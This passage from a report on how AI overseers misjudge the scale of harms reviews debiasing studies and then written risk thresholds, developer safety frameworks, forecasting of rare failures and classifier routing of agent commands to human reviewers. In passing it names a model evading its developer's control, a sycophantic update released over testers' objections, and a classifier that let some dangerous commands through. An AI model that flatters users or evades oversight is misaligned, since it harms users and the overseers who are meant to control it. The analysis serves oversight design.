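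## Training, comparison and presentation: what makes judgments follow numbers

If a short reminder about humanity's future can change how people judge extinction, employers might hope to correct overseers' response to scale with an equally brief intervention. Psychologists have tested explaining a bias to people, showing them several cases together, rewording the numbers and giving longer training. A few of these studies involved professionals, but none involved people who oversee AI.

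### A lesson that made people give less

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) compared gifts to Rokia, the girl in Mali, with gifts prompted by statistics about hunger in Africa. They also tested whether a lesson about the identifiable victim effect changed what people gave. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Half had first read that people typically react more strongly to specific people in trouble than to statistics, with the example of a baby who fell into a well in Texas and received more than $700,000.

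| Average gift | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson almost closed the gap, but by cutting gifts to Rokia, and average giving fell from $2.00 to $1.31. Although it got people to treat named and unnamed victims more alike, it would be counterproductive for anyone trying to get more help to hungry people.

Small and colleagues wondered whether people had taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly", so they told another group that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The new wording made no significant difference. In a third study, people gave an average of $2.38 when they read only about Rokia and $1.43 when the same letter also included the statistics. In a fourth, people gave less to Rokia if they had just solved arithmetic problems than if they had just described their feelings, but which exercise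 they did made no difference when the gifts were for many people. The researchers concluded that careful thought can weaken sympathy for one person but doesn't create it for many.

This result would worry anyone planning a workshop for overseers, but it depends on a gap that did not reappear when Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the research in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. In the first of the original studies, the type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts that the other factors did not explain. For the replication, FORRT lists a confidence interval with an upper limit of 0.3%. Feldman also points to an older study of 12,802 people in which the correlation was 0.004.

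If people don't already favour Rokia, a lesson can't reduce that favouritism. The original drop came from groups of about thirty people and may have been chance. We therefore have little reason to believe that such lessons either work or backfire. Small and colleagues also taught people about named and unnamed victims, and didn't test whether explaining scope neglect makes people respond more to 10,000 victims than to 100.

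### Seeing two numbers together

Comparison has better support. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) describes an experiment in which people who saw both requests were willing to give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 (an exponent b of about 1). People who saw only one request offered about the same for either number (b of about 0).

This fits the earlier point that numbers are hard to judge on their own. Meier notes that most people already think the number of victims should matter, so comparison only needs to give them a scale for judging that number, not make them feel more.

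The comparison may not have to be simultaneous. Garinther and colleagues, whose experiments Meier reviews, found that people gave more to larger groups whether the requests appeared together or one after another. This matters for approvers, who usually read one report at a time but can remember the last one. In one other experiment, however, people gave about equally to one victim and to a group when they could compare them, and in another they still gave less to the larger group.

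SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. It describes a replication, with 403 people, of a 1998 paper by Christopher Hsee, which found that people who judge options separately sometimes prefer the one that offers less, while people who compare them prefer the one that offers more. The mistake in separate judgments reappeared in all three studies, but the benefit of comparison was much weaker, with effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.09 where Hsee had reported 0.92 and 0.37. The old and new figures were calculated slightly differently, but the drop is still large enough to take seriously.

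Meier looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in more than 60,000 campaigns on GoFundMe, where visitors browse a grid of appeals. Because pictures of a college football team and a sick child will attract different sums for reasons unrelated to the number of faces, Meier compared campaigns in the same category with similar descriptions. Campaigns that showed more people raised more money, or at least no less.

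This counts against compassion fade in real giving, but it only weakly supports comparison as a remedy. None of the donors in Meier's study were known to have seen an appeal on its own, and some visitors may have followed a friend's link straight to one campaign. The number of people in a photograph also isn't the number who will benefit. The earlier figure of about $25 for each extra person comes from the same site, so it adds little independent support.

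Even when comparison works, it may change how people divide their help without increasing the total. Small and colleagues cite an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people who could give to one child, a group or both treated the child and the group about equally. But fewer people donated, and the average gift was smaller, than when people saw only one appeal. A safety team dividing forty hours between two faults mainly needs to rank them correctly. But an approver has to decide whether a fault is bad enough to block a release, and seeing it beside a worse one could make it look acceptable.

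### Starting with the smaller harm

The order of a comparison also matters. In *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser, Silver and Small asked people how severely to punish sexual misconduct by the comedian Louis C.K. and the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose actions the researchers treated as more serious. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who judged C.K. first gave him 4.9 and Weinstein 7.8, while those who judged Weinstein first gave him 7.6 and C.K. 5.5. Judging Weinstein first narrowed the gap from 2.9 points to 2.1 and raised the share of people who gave both men the same score from 6% to 17%.

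Order also affected the prison sentences people set for crimes that differed only in the number of victims, such as a knife attack on one elderly person or on two. The sentences were more similar when people began with the attack on two. In another experiment, people compared a drunk driver who killed three people with one who killed one. They were more likely to call for equal punishment when asked which driver deserved less than when asked which deserved more.

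Geiser and colleagues suggest that people dislike lowering a score because it can look like making excuses for the offender. The published paper, *Reluctance to Downplay*, extends the work to seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. The difference between the two orders was larger when a judgment reflected on the judge's own moral character.

A safety team that reviews its worst incident first may therefore score the milder ones too close to it. If these results carry over, the team would do better to start with the smallest incident and ask how much worse each new one is. But the people in these experiments were punishing offenders, and a team choosing which software to repair may feel less pressure to sound severe.

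### The same risk as a percentage and as a count

Rewording a risk can change professionals' decisions. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, describes an experiment from 2000 in which Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about discharging a psychiatric patient. Among clinicians who read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

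In follow-up studies, people given the percentage imagined one man who would probably hurt nobody, while people given the count imagined violent patients, including "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

The effect may depend on the reader. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports a later survey of 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Counts again led to more cautious decisions, as did vivid descriptions of the violence, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Perhaps these psychologists found it easier to picture what a violent patient might do. If so, a count could affect a red-teamer who has read hundreds of dangerous conversations more than it affects an executive who has read none.

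The experiment doesn't show which clinicians made the better decision, since both groups had the same information about the risk. Counts made clinicians more cautious. To find out whether counts also made them more sensitive to the size of the risk, researchers would have to check whether refusals rose more from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100 than from 10% to 20%.

### What 1.2 million leaves out

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning can also be written as 1.2 million people. This changes more than the format change the clinicians saw, because it leaves out the total, which "20 of every 100" includes.

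The percentage can make the problem look negligible, as OpenAI's critics said, so an overseer who wants to know how much a repair could achieve should look at the count. If better answers helped 1% of those 1.2 million people, they would help 12,000 people a week.

The count can mislead someone who wants to know how safe a product is. It can rise as a large service grows, even if the service's fault becomes less common, and it can be lower for a small rival that has the same fault more often.

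| | Weekly users | Share affected | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large service last year | 500 million | 0.20% | 1 million |
| Large service now | 800 million | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Small rival now | 8 million | 1.5% | 120,000 |

The large service harms 200,000 more people than it did last year, yet each user's risk has fallen by a quarter. It also harms ten times as many people as its rival, although the rival's users are ten times as likely to be harmed. Fixing the large service would do more good, but someone choosing between the two products would be safer with the large one. A headline that gave only the number of people harmed would steer that person towards the riskier product.

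Printing the total beside the count may not be enough, because people can read it and still give it too little weight. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

Percentage changes leave out even more, because they omit the starting rate. As *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* explains, mammography's 25% reduction in deaths from breast cancer means one fewer death per 1,000 women, which implies a fall from four to three. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* notes that a treatment that halves the risk of death saves 50 lives per 1,000 patients if the original risk was 10%, but only 5 if it was 1%. OpenAI's reported improvement of 65% to 80%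 also omits the starting rate.

### Units that add up

Some units make the quantity that matters hard to see, even when no figure is missing. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from fuel economy. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons, while replacing one that does 34 with one that does 50 saves about 0.94. People see more easily that the first change saves more when the figures are in gallons per 100 miles, because they can subtract one from the other. Counts of harms per week have the same advantage over percentages of different totals.

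They also make it possible to group small risks. Suppose a release report lists thirty faults, each of which causes a serious error in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. An approver who considers each one alone may dismiss all thirty. Together they cause serious errors in 0.03% of conversations, or 300,000 a week on a service that handles a billion conversations a week.

Risks can also be grouped over time. If each of an AI agent's commands has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing damage, a developer can reasonably approve any one of them. A developer who approves 100 a day will approve 25,000 in a 250-day working year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of those commands does damage is 1 − 0.9999^25,000, or about 92%.

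Grouping works badly when the harms are very different. An overseer who sees a total of 300,000 errors could miss that one of the thirty faults kills people while the others waste users' time. If several faults affect the same users, adding up the counts also overstates how many people are affected.

A large total can be harder to judge than the same harm expressed as a rate. In the study of war deaths mentioned earlier, people's responses were far from proportional to the total number killed but almost exactly proportional to the number killed per day. If the same is true of harms from AI, an overseer might respond better to "two people every second" than to 1.2 million a week, although the rates are the same. One study of wars is weak evidence for redesigning safety reports, but developers could test both versions cheaply.

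### Training games and a doomed race

Training could in principle help overseers with any report, whereas better reports depend on someone choosing the right figures. Morewedge and colleagues tested this kind of training in two experiments. Participants either watched a 30-minute video about three common biases or played a detective game for about an hour. The game prompted biased judgments, then showed players how biased they had been and gave them practice problems.

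In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training. The game reduced their bias scores by 46% immediately and by 35% two months later, while the video reduced them by 19% and 20%. In the second experiment, which had 238 people and covered different biases, the game reduced scores by 32% immediately and by 24% after three months. These are large effects for such brief training. But neither experiment had an untrained group, so we can't tell how much people would have improved just by taking similar tests again. About a fifth of participants also dropped out before the follow-up.

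People often do well on tests that resemble their training and then revert to old habits at work. The review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* therefore counts training as transferring only if it improves real behaviour on unfamiliar problems when people don't know they are being tested.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, came close to that standard. They studied 290 graduate business students who had signed up for the detective game. In an ordinary class, the students also decided whether a racing team should compete on a cold day, without knowing that the case was connected to the game. The researchers had adapted the case from a teaching exercise based on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986.

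The case resembles a release decision. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and looked inconclusive by itself. Another showed the races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Similarly, an overseer needs to know the total number of cases as well as the number of harms.

Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. The article's abstract originally described this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the two percentages. The benefit had not declined significantly among students who had played six or seven weeks earlier.

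The students chose their own training dates, so the better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only students who played within three days of the case. The difference was larger in that group, at 48% against 73%, which makes early sign-up a less likely explanation. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out that this is only one field experiment, and most of the trained students in the full sample still made the wrong choice, which was to race.

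For overseers, the larger problem is that none of these studies trained people to respond to scale. The games and videos covered six biases, including the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing*, designed training for ten, including insensitivity to sample size. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* lists others that training has reduced, such as overconfidence, but scope neglect is in none of these three groups.

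Some of this training could still help an approver who has seen fifty safe commands, because the second game taught players that large samples are more reliable than small ones. But skill in one task often doesn't carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge, and that doctors respond to the wording of survival statistics just as patients do. An overseer who has learned to test a hypothesis properly may still react the same way to 2,000 victims as to 200,000.

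### Making overseers answer for their judgments

Employers could also hold overseers responsible for how well they respond to numbers, but Morewedge and colleagues warn that stronger incentives can make a bias worse if people don't know how they are biased or use the wrong method to correct it. They cite a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock for this. They also describe Israeli daycare centres that fined parents for arriving late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra childcare.

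In Geiser's experiments, people distinguished less between large and small wrongs when a low score might make them look callous, and observers' judgments of character seemed to encourage this. An approver who has to defend every score in public might therefore rate all harms as grave, which would make the scores useless for setting priorities. Requiring the approver to explain how the ranking follows from the number of people harmed might avoid this, since it rewards distinguishing between cases.

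### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they make people respond to scale. The order would be different for other biases, where training has the most impressive results.

| Remedy | Evidence | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing cases | Several experiments found a stronger response to numbers, but others were mixed | Volunteers and donors |
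| Giving counts as well as percentages | Counts changed decisions, but may only have increased caution | Clinicians |
| Debiasing training | Large, lasting effects on other biases | Volunteers and business students |
| Grouping small risks | Sound arithmetic, little evidence about behaviour | Almost nobody |
| Accountability | Could help or do harm | Mostly people judging offenders |
| A lesson about identifiable victims | The original bias did not replicate | People on a university campus |

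Comparison comes first because it is the only remedy here found to make people's responses follow the number at stake more closely when researchers varied that number. Counts are the only remedy tested on professionals making the kind of decision they make at work.

Without waiting for better studies, a developer could include in each report on a new fault the number of people harmed each week, the share of users that number represents, and the same two figures for a milder fault and a worse one that the approver already knows. This would take a few minutes to prepare. The developer could also randomly leave the two familiar faults out of some reports to test whether they affect approvers' judgments.

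## Written thresholds and procedures: deciding before the case arrives

An approver who sees a new fault alongside two familiar ones still has to decide, with a launch pending, how much harm is too much. Developers and legislators can settle part of this beforehand by writing down how large a harm must be to trigger a given response. The approver then has to judge whether the harm meets the threshold, and how strongly they react to the number of victims matters less. Such rules already bind the people who approve AI models, but there is little evidence on how these rules change decisions. The argument for most of them rests on arithmetic and practice in other industries.

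### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

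The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the 50-person threshold from the final law, which New York will enforce from January 2027. The figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier draft of the California bill, as summarised by the California Assembly, set the threshold at 100.

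Neither law sets a numerical limit on how likely such an incident may be, and neither bans a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The definition determines which dangers a developer must assess, plan for and report. Each developer then chooses its own thresholds for action and is legally required to follow them.

Both laws open with a finding that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A single threshold can't make care proportional, because it puts an incident with 51 victims in the same category as one with five million. But it does prevent a developer from leaving the larger incident out of its assessment because five million victims are hard to imagine.

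### What the developers have written

Developers' documents set very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, uses their figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Its *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude".

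Anthropic sets no number of deaths for catastrophic risk in general, but gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new biological or chemical weapons, its benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Its policy is more exact about research, where one threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm without giving figures for either. But it explicitly tells reviewers to consider how widely a model will be deployed, and therefore how many people will use it.

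Nobody can count a model's victims before its release, so developers set capability thresholds, which are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating requires stronger safeguards. The people who assigned it had to judge what Astra could do, which is easier to test, and did not have to estimate afresh how many victims such attacks might have.

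OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. An approver who takes fifty safe commands as proof of safety does the opposite, assuming there is no danger because none has appeared so far.

### Ten thousand incidents with one victim each

The model in the earlier drug-dose example harms 10,000 people a week, but this would not be a catastrophic risk under either law. Each wrong answer looks like a separate incident with one victim. The California law doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that a single faulty release is a single incident. Even then, bad medical advice isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus on catastrophic risk with concerns about bias, misinformation and privacy. These problems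 often do a little harm to a great many people.

The company frameworks are also least developed for widespread harm. Their closest category is manipulation of public opinion, and both OpenAI and Google call their approach to it exploratory. OpenAI expects to handle it mainly by monitoring models after release. Monitoring can catch a common fault quickly, but only after it has reached users. The companies have other policies for lesser harms, so a fault below the frameworks' thresholds may still be addressed.

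A developer could close the gap with a second threshold for total harm over a period, regardless of the number of incidents. For example, the developer could require a senior review of any fault likely to seriously injure more than 50 people in a month. If the drug answers caused serious injuries, they would exceed that limit in under an hour.

### How often may fifty people die?

Many regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites use a frequency–fatality chart, or F-N curve, to judge the risk of accidents of different sizes. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Analysts plot their estimates for a site, and the regulator draws a limit line across the chart. If the site's curve rises above the line at any point, the regulator considers the risk too high.

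Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The American AI laws use almost the same number of victims but set no frequency limit.

A regulator can extend that point into a line by making the permitted frequency F inversely proportional to the number of deaths N, as in F = 0.01/N. An accident ten times as deadly must then be ten times as rare. This treats harm as proportional to deaths, which corresponds to an exponent b of 1 in the formula for concern. For many years the Netherlands used a steeper line, F = 0.001/N², on which an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. That corresponds to a b of 2, whereas psychophysical numbing corresponds to a b below 1.

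Suppose an AI system runs industrial equipment, and analysts estimate that each year it has a 1-in-5,000 chance of an accident that kills 20 people, a 1-in-50,000 chance of one that kills 200, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of one that kills 2,000. F includes all accidents that kill at least a given number of people, so the table adds these chances together. It compares the totals with a proportional line and a steeper one, both drawn through the British point.

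| Deaths | Estimated frequency per year | Proportional limit | Steeper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 200 or more | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 2,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8 million |

On the proportional line, the system fails only because of the largest accident, which is twice as likely as the limit allows. On the steeper line, it also fails at 200 deaths, and the largest accident would have to be 80 times rarer to pass. An approver who relied on experience would probably worry least about the largest accident, although it accounts for about 70% of the expected deaths.

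A chart that starts at one death can also catch harms that the single-incident test misses. If even 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous drug answers were fatal, about 520 people would die each year, each in a separate incident, while the proportional line allows one such death every hundred years.

Supporters of steeper lines argue that besides killing people, a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and end public trust in an industry. Critics reply that a hundred accidents with ten deaths each kill as many people as one with a thousand, so a regulator who spends extra to prevent the single disaster may let more people die overall. In 1984 Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no formula based only on deaths can capture an accident's impact on society. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology may matter more than a deadly train crash if it suggests that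 worse is to come.

The critics seem right for the range the table covers, since 200 deaths aren't obviously more than ten times as bad as 20. Extra weight is easier to defend near the top of the scale, where an accident could threaten the survival of a whole group.

### Scores that multiply

Written procedures can also change what raters and reviewers record. A rating on a single slider can't show whether a fault is severe or just common, so a form should have separate fields for frequency, the number of people affected and severity. The developer then needs a sensible way to combine the answers.

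In a study by Barnett and colleagues, AI harms had separate scores from 1 to 5 for severity, number affected and plausibility. To compare policies, the researchers added the improvements in severity and number affected, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. They used plausibility only to exclude policies whose scenarios scored below 3. With those weights, going from "a small number of people" to most of society counts for 1.4 points, while going from the lowest severity to the highest counts for 2.6. Analysts can choose other weights, and the method wasn't designed for ranking software faults. Calculating expected harm requires multiplying the factors. A safety team that ranked faults by such a sum would be adding them instead, as people did when they judged declines in animal species.

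Adding scores does work if each step on every scale stands for a tenfold change, because adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. In the earlier example, dangerous drug answers appeared in 1 of every 10^5 conversations, out of 10^9 a week, and each did roughly 10^2 points of harm, so they score −5 + 9 + 2 = 6. The misleading answers about household bills score −2 + 9 + 1 = 8. The two-step gap means that the expected harm from the bill answers is roughly a hundred times greater, and reviewers only had to choose the right power of ten for each number. The form should still show the separate scores, so that an approver who shares Voorhoeve's view can put deaths ahead of small losses.

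### From a thousand tests to a hundred thousand users

Frequency is hard to score before a launch, when the fault may not have appeared at all. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can help. It has five steps:

1. Collect test queries similar to those that users will send, for instance 1,000 of them.
2. For each query, estimate p, the chance of a bad answer, either by generating many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular one.
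3. Take the ten queries with the highest chances and note how rare queries that risky are.
4. Convert each chance to −log(−log p) and fit a straight line between this score and the logarithm of the rarity.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after launch.

The conversion in the fourth step means that if each chance is written as 1 in 10^z, z shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a bad answer (z = 6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance (z = 4), so z has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives about 1.78, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have about a 1-in-60 chance, far higher than any query in the tests.

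In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they falsely reassure developers. Jones and colleagues also found that total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small chances add up over many queries.

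The method relies on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can make its results inaccurate. It also assumes that users will behave like the test queries, but attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it on query sets at most about a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the trend to continue that far but lacked the resources to check.

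A developer can use even a rough forecast in a written rule, such as delaying a launch if the chance of a given failure in the first week exceeds 1%. The developer could also update the forecast with data from real use, which would reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests.

### Fewer requests for people to read

Rules can also determine which cases reach a person. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an AI agent's commands is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of the dangerous commands, the share Anthropic's classifier blocked in its test, along with 1% of the harmless ones. If people reviewed everything it flagged, they would read 1,088 of every 100,000 commands, and 89 of those would be dangerous. Dangerous commands would make up about 8% of what they read, compared with 0.1% of all commands. That should make reviewers less likely to miss one, if the research on rare targets carries over.

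The other 11 dangerous commands would go through without a person seeing them, and some of them might be the most harmful. The rule should therefore send certain commands to a person even if the classifier doesn't flag them, such as commands that delete shared data or publish files outside the company. Anthropic's experiment didn't test dividing the work this way, because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

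### How many worried testers are enough?

OpenAI overrode its uneasy testers when it launched the sycophantic update, and has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the scores look good. A rule that lets testers stop a launch needs to specify how many of them must object.

Suppose ten testers try each model, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless one and a 30% chance of objecting to one with a serious fault. If they judge independently and one objection is enough to stop a model, they would stop 97% of the faulty models but also 40% of the harmless ones. Requiring two objections would lower those figures to 85% and 9%. If the testers discuss a model, they will tend to agree, so a second objection would add less evidence.

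A developer can get most of both benefits by letting one objection delay a launch for a short check, and blocking the launch only if the check finds a problem or more testers object. Toyota's factories have a similar rule, under which any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the production line stops if the team can't solve the problem in time. Car defects are easier to recognise than flattery, but if an objection delays a launch by only a day or two, testers don't have to be right very often for the checks to be worthwhile.

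### Do AI judges respond to scale?

Many of these procedures could use AI models to score harms, but this would help little if the models neglected scope too. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?* describes an informal test of an early model, gpt-3.5-turbo. The model had to say what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose a day of work a week. Its answer stayed the same once the problem affected more than 25% of the workforce. The answer also hardly changed if affected employees could not work at all, and asking the model to explain its reasoning did not fix this insensitivity.

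When the tester asked about every size of problem in one chat, starting with the smallest, the answers did rise with the size. People respond similarly in joint evaluation, where they consider options side by side. But the test was quick and rough, and the models of 2026 are so much more capable that we can learn little about them from it.

An AI judge's training may matter more than its general ability. Barnett and colleagues used a language model they had aligned with ordinary people's ratings. This suits their aim of predicting how people will perceive a harm, but such a judge could also copy people's weak response to numbers.

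Developers can test AI judges more easily than human ones, because they can repeat the test suggested earlier for raters thousands of times, each in a fresh chat. If the judge's urgency score doesn't rise with the number of users affected, developers could have the judge estimate frequency, number affected and severity separately, then use an ordinary program to multiply them.

### Moving the line

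Written thresholds bind a company only until it changes them. OpenAI once said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. According to Constantin, OpenAI began its latest revision after Astra neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI did then rate Astra critical, however.

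Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but still argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises that nobody keeps. Making allowances for rivals can also leave the total risk high. Five developers might each release a dangerous model because the other four have done so, and each may be right that its own model adds little risk.

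The new laws make it harder for large developers to loosen their rules quietly, because they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Compliance with the rules is more difficult to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

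### Uncertain odds and shared blame

Thresholds can also look more precise than the estimates behind them. Chemical engineers have decades of records on failed valves and pumps, whereas AI experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by more than a factor of 100. Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

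But approvers face the same uncertainty without a rule, and a rule can settle in advance how to handle it. Suppose an approver thinks the yearly chance of an accident with 50 deaths is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is above the British limit of 1 in 5,000. An approver who picked the lower estimate would find the system well within the limit. A rule can prevent this by requiring the average, or by treating a threshold as crossed until someone shows it hasn't been.

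A third worry is that approvers will stop feeling responsible for harm that their rules permit. Someone who releases a model expected to cause 40 deaths can point out that the limit was 50. New York's law leaves room for this by letting a developer argue that someone else is to blame for a catastrophe. One remedy is to make a named person sign a prediction as well as a decision. OpenAI already has to document why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If the document also gave the number of people the approver expected the model to harm in its first month, the company could later compare it with the actual number.
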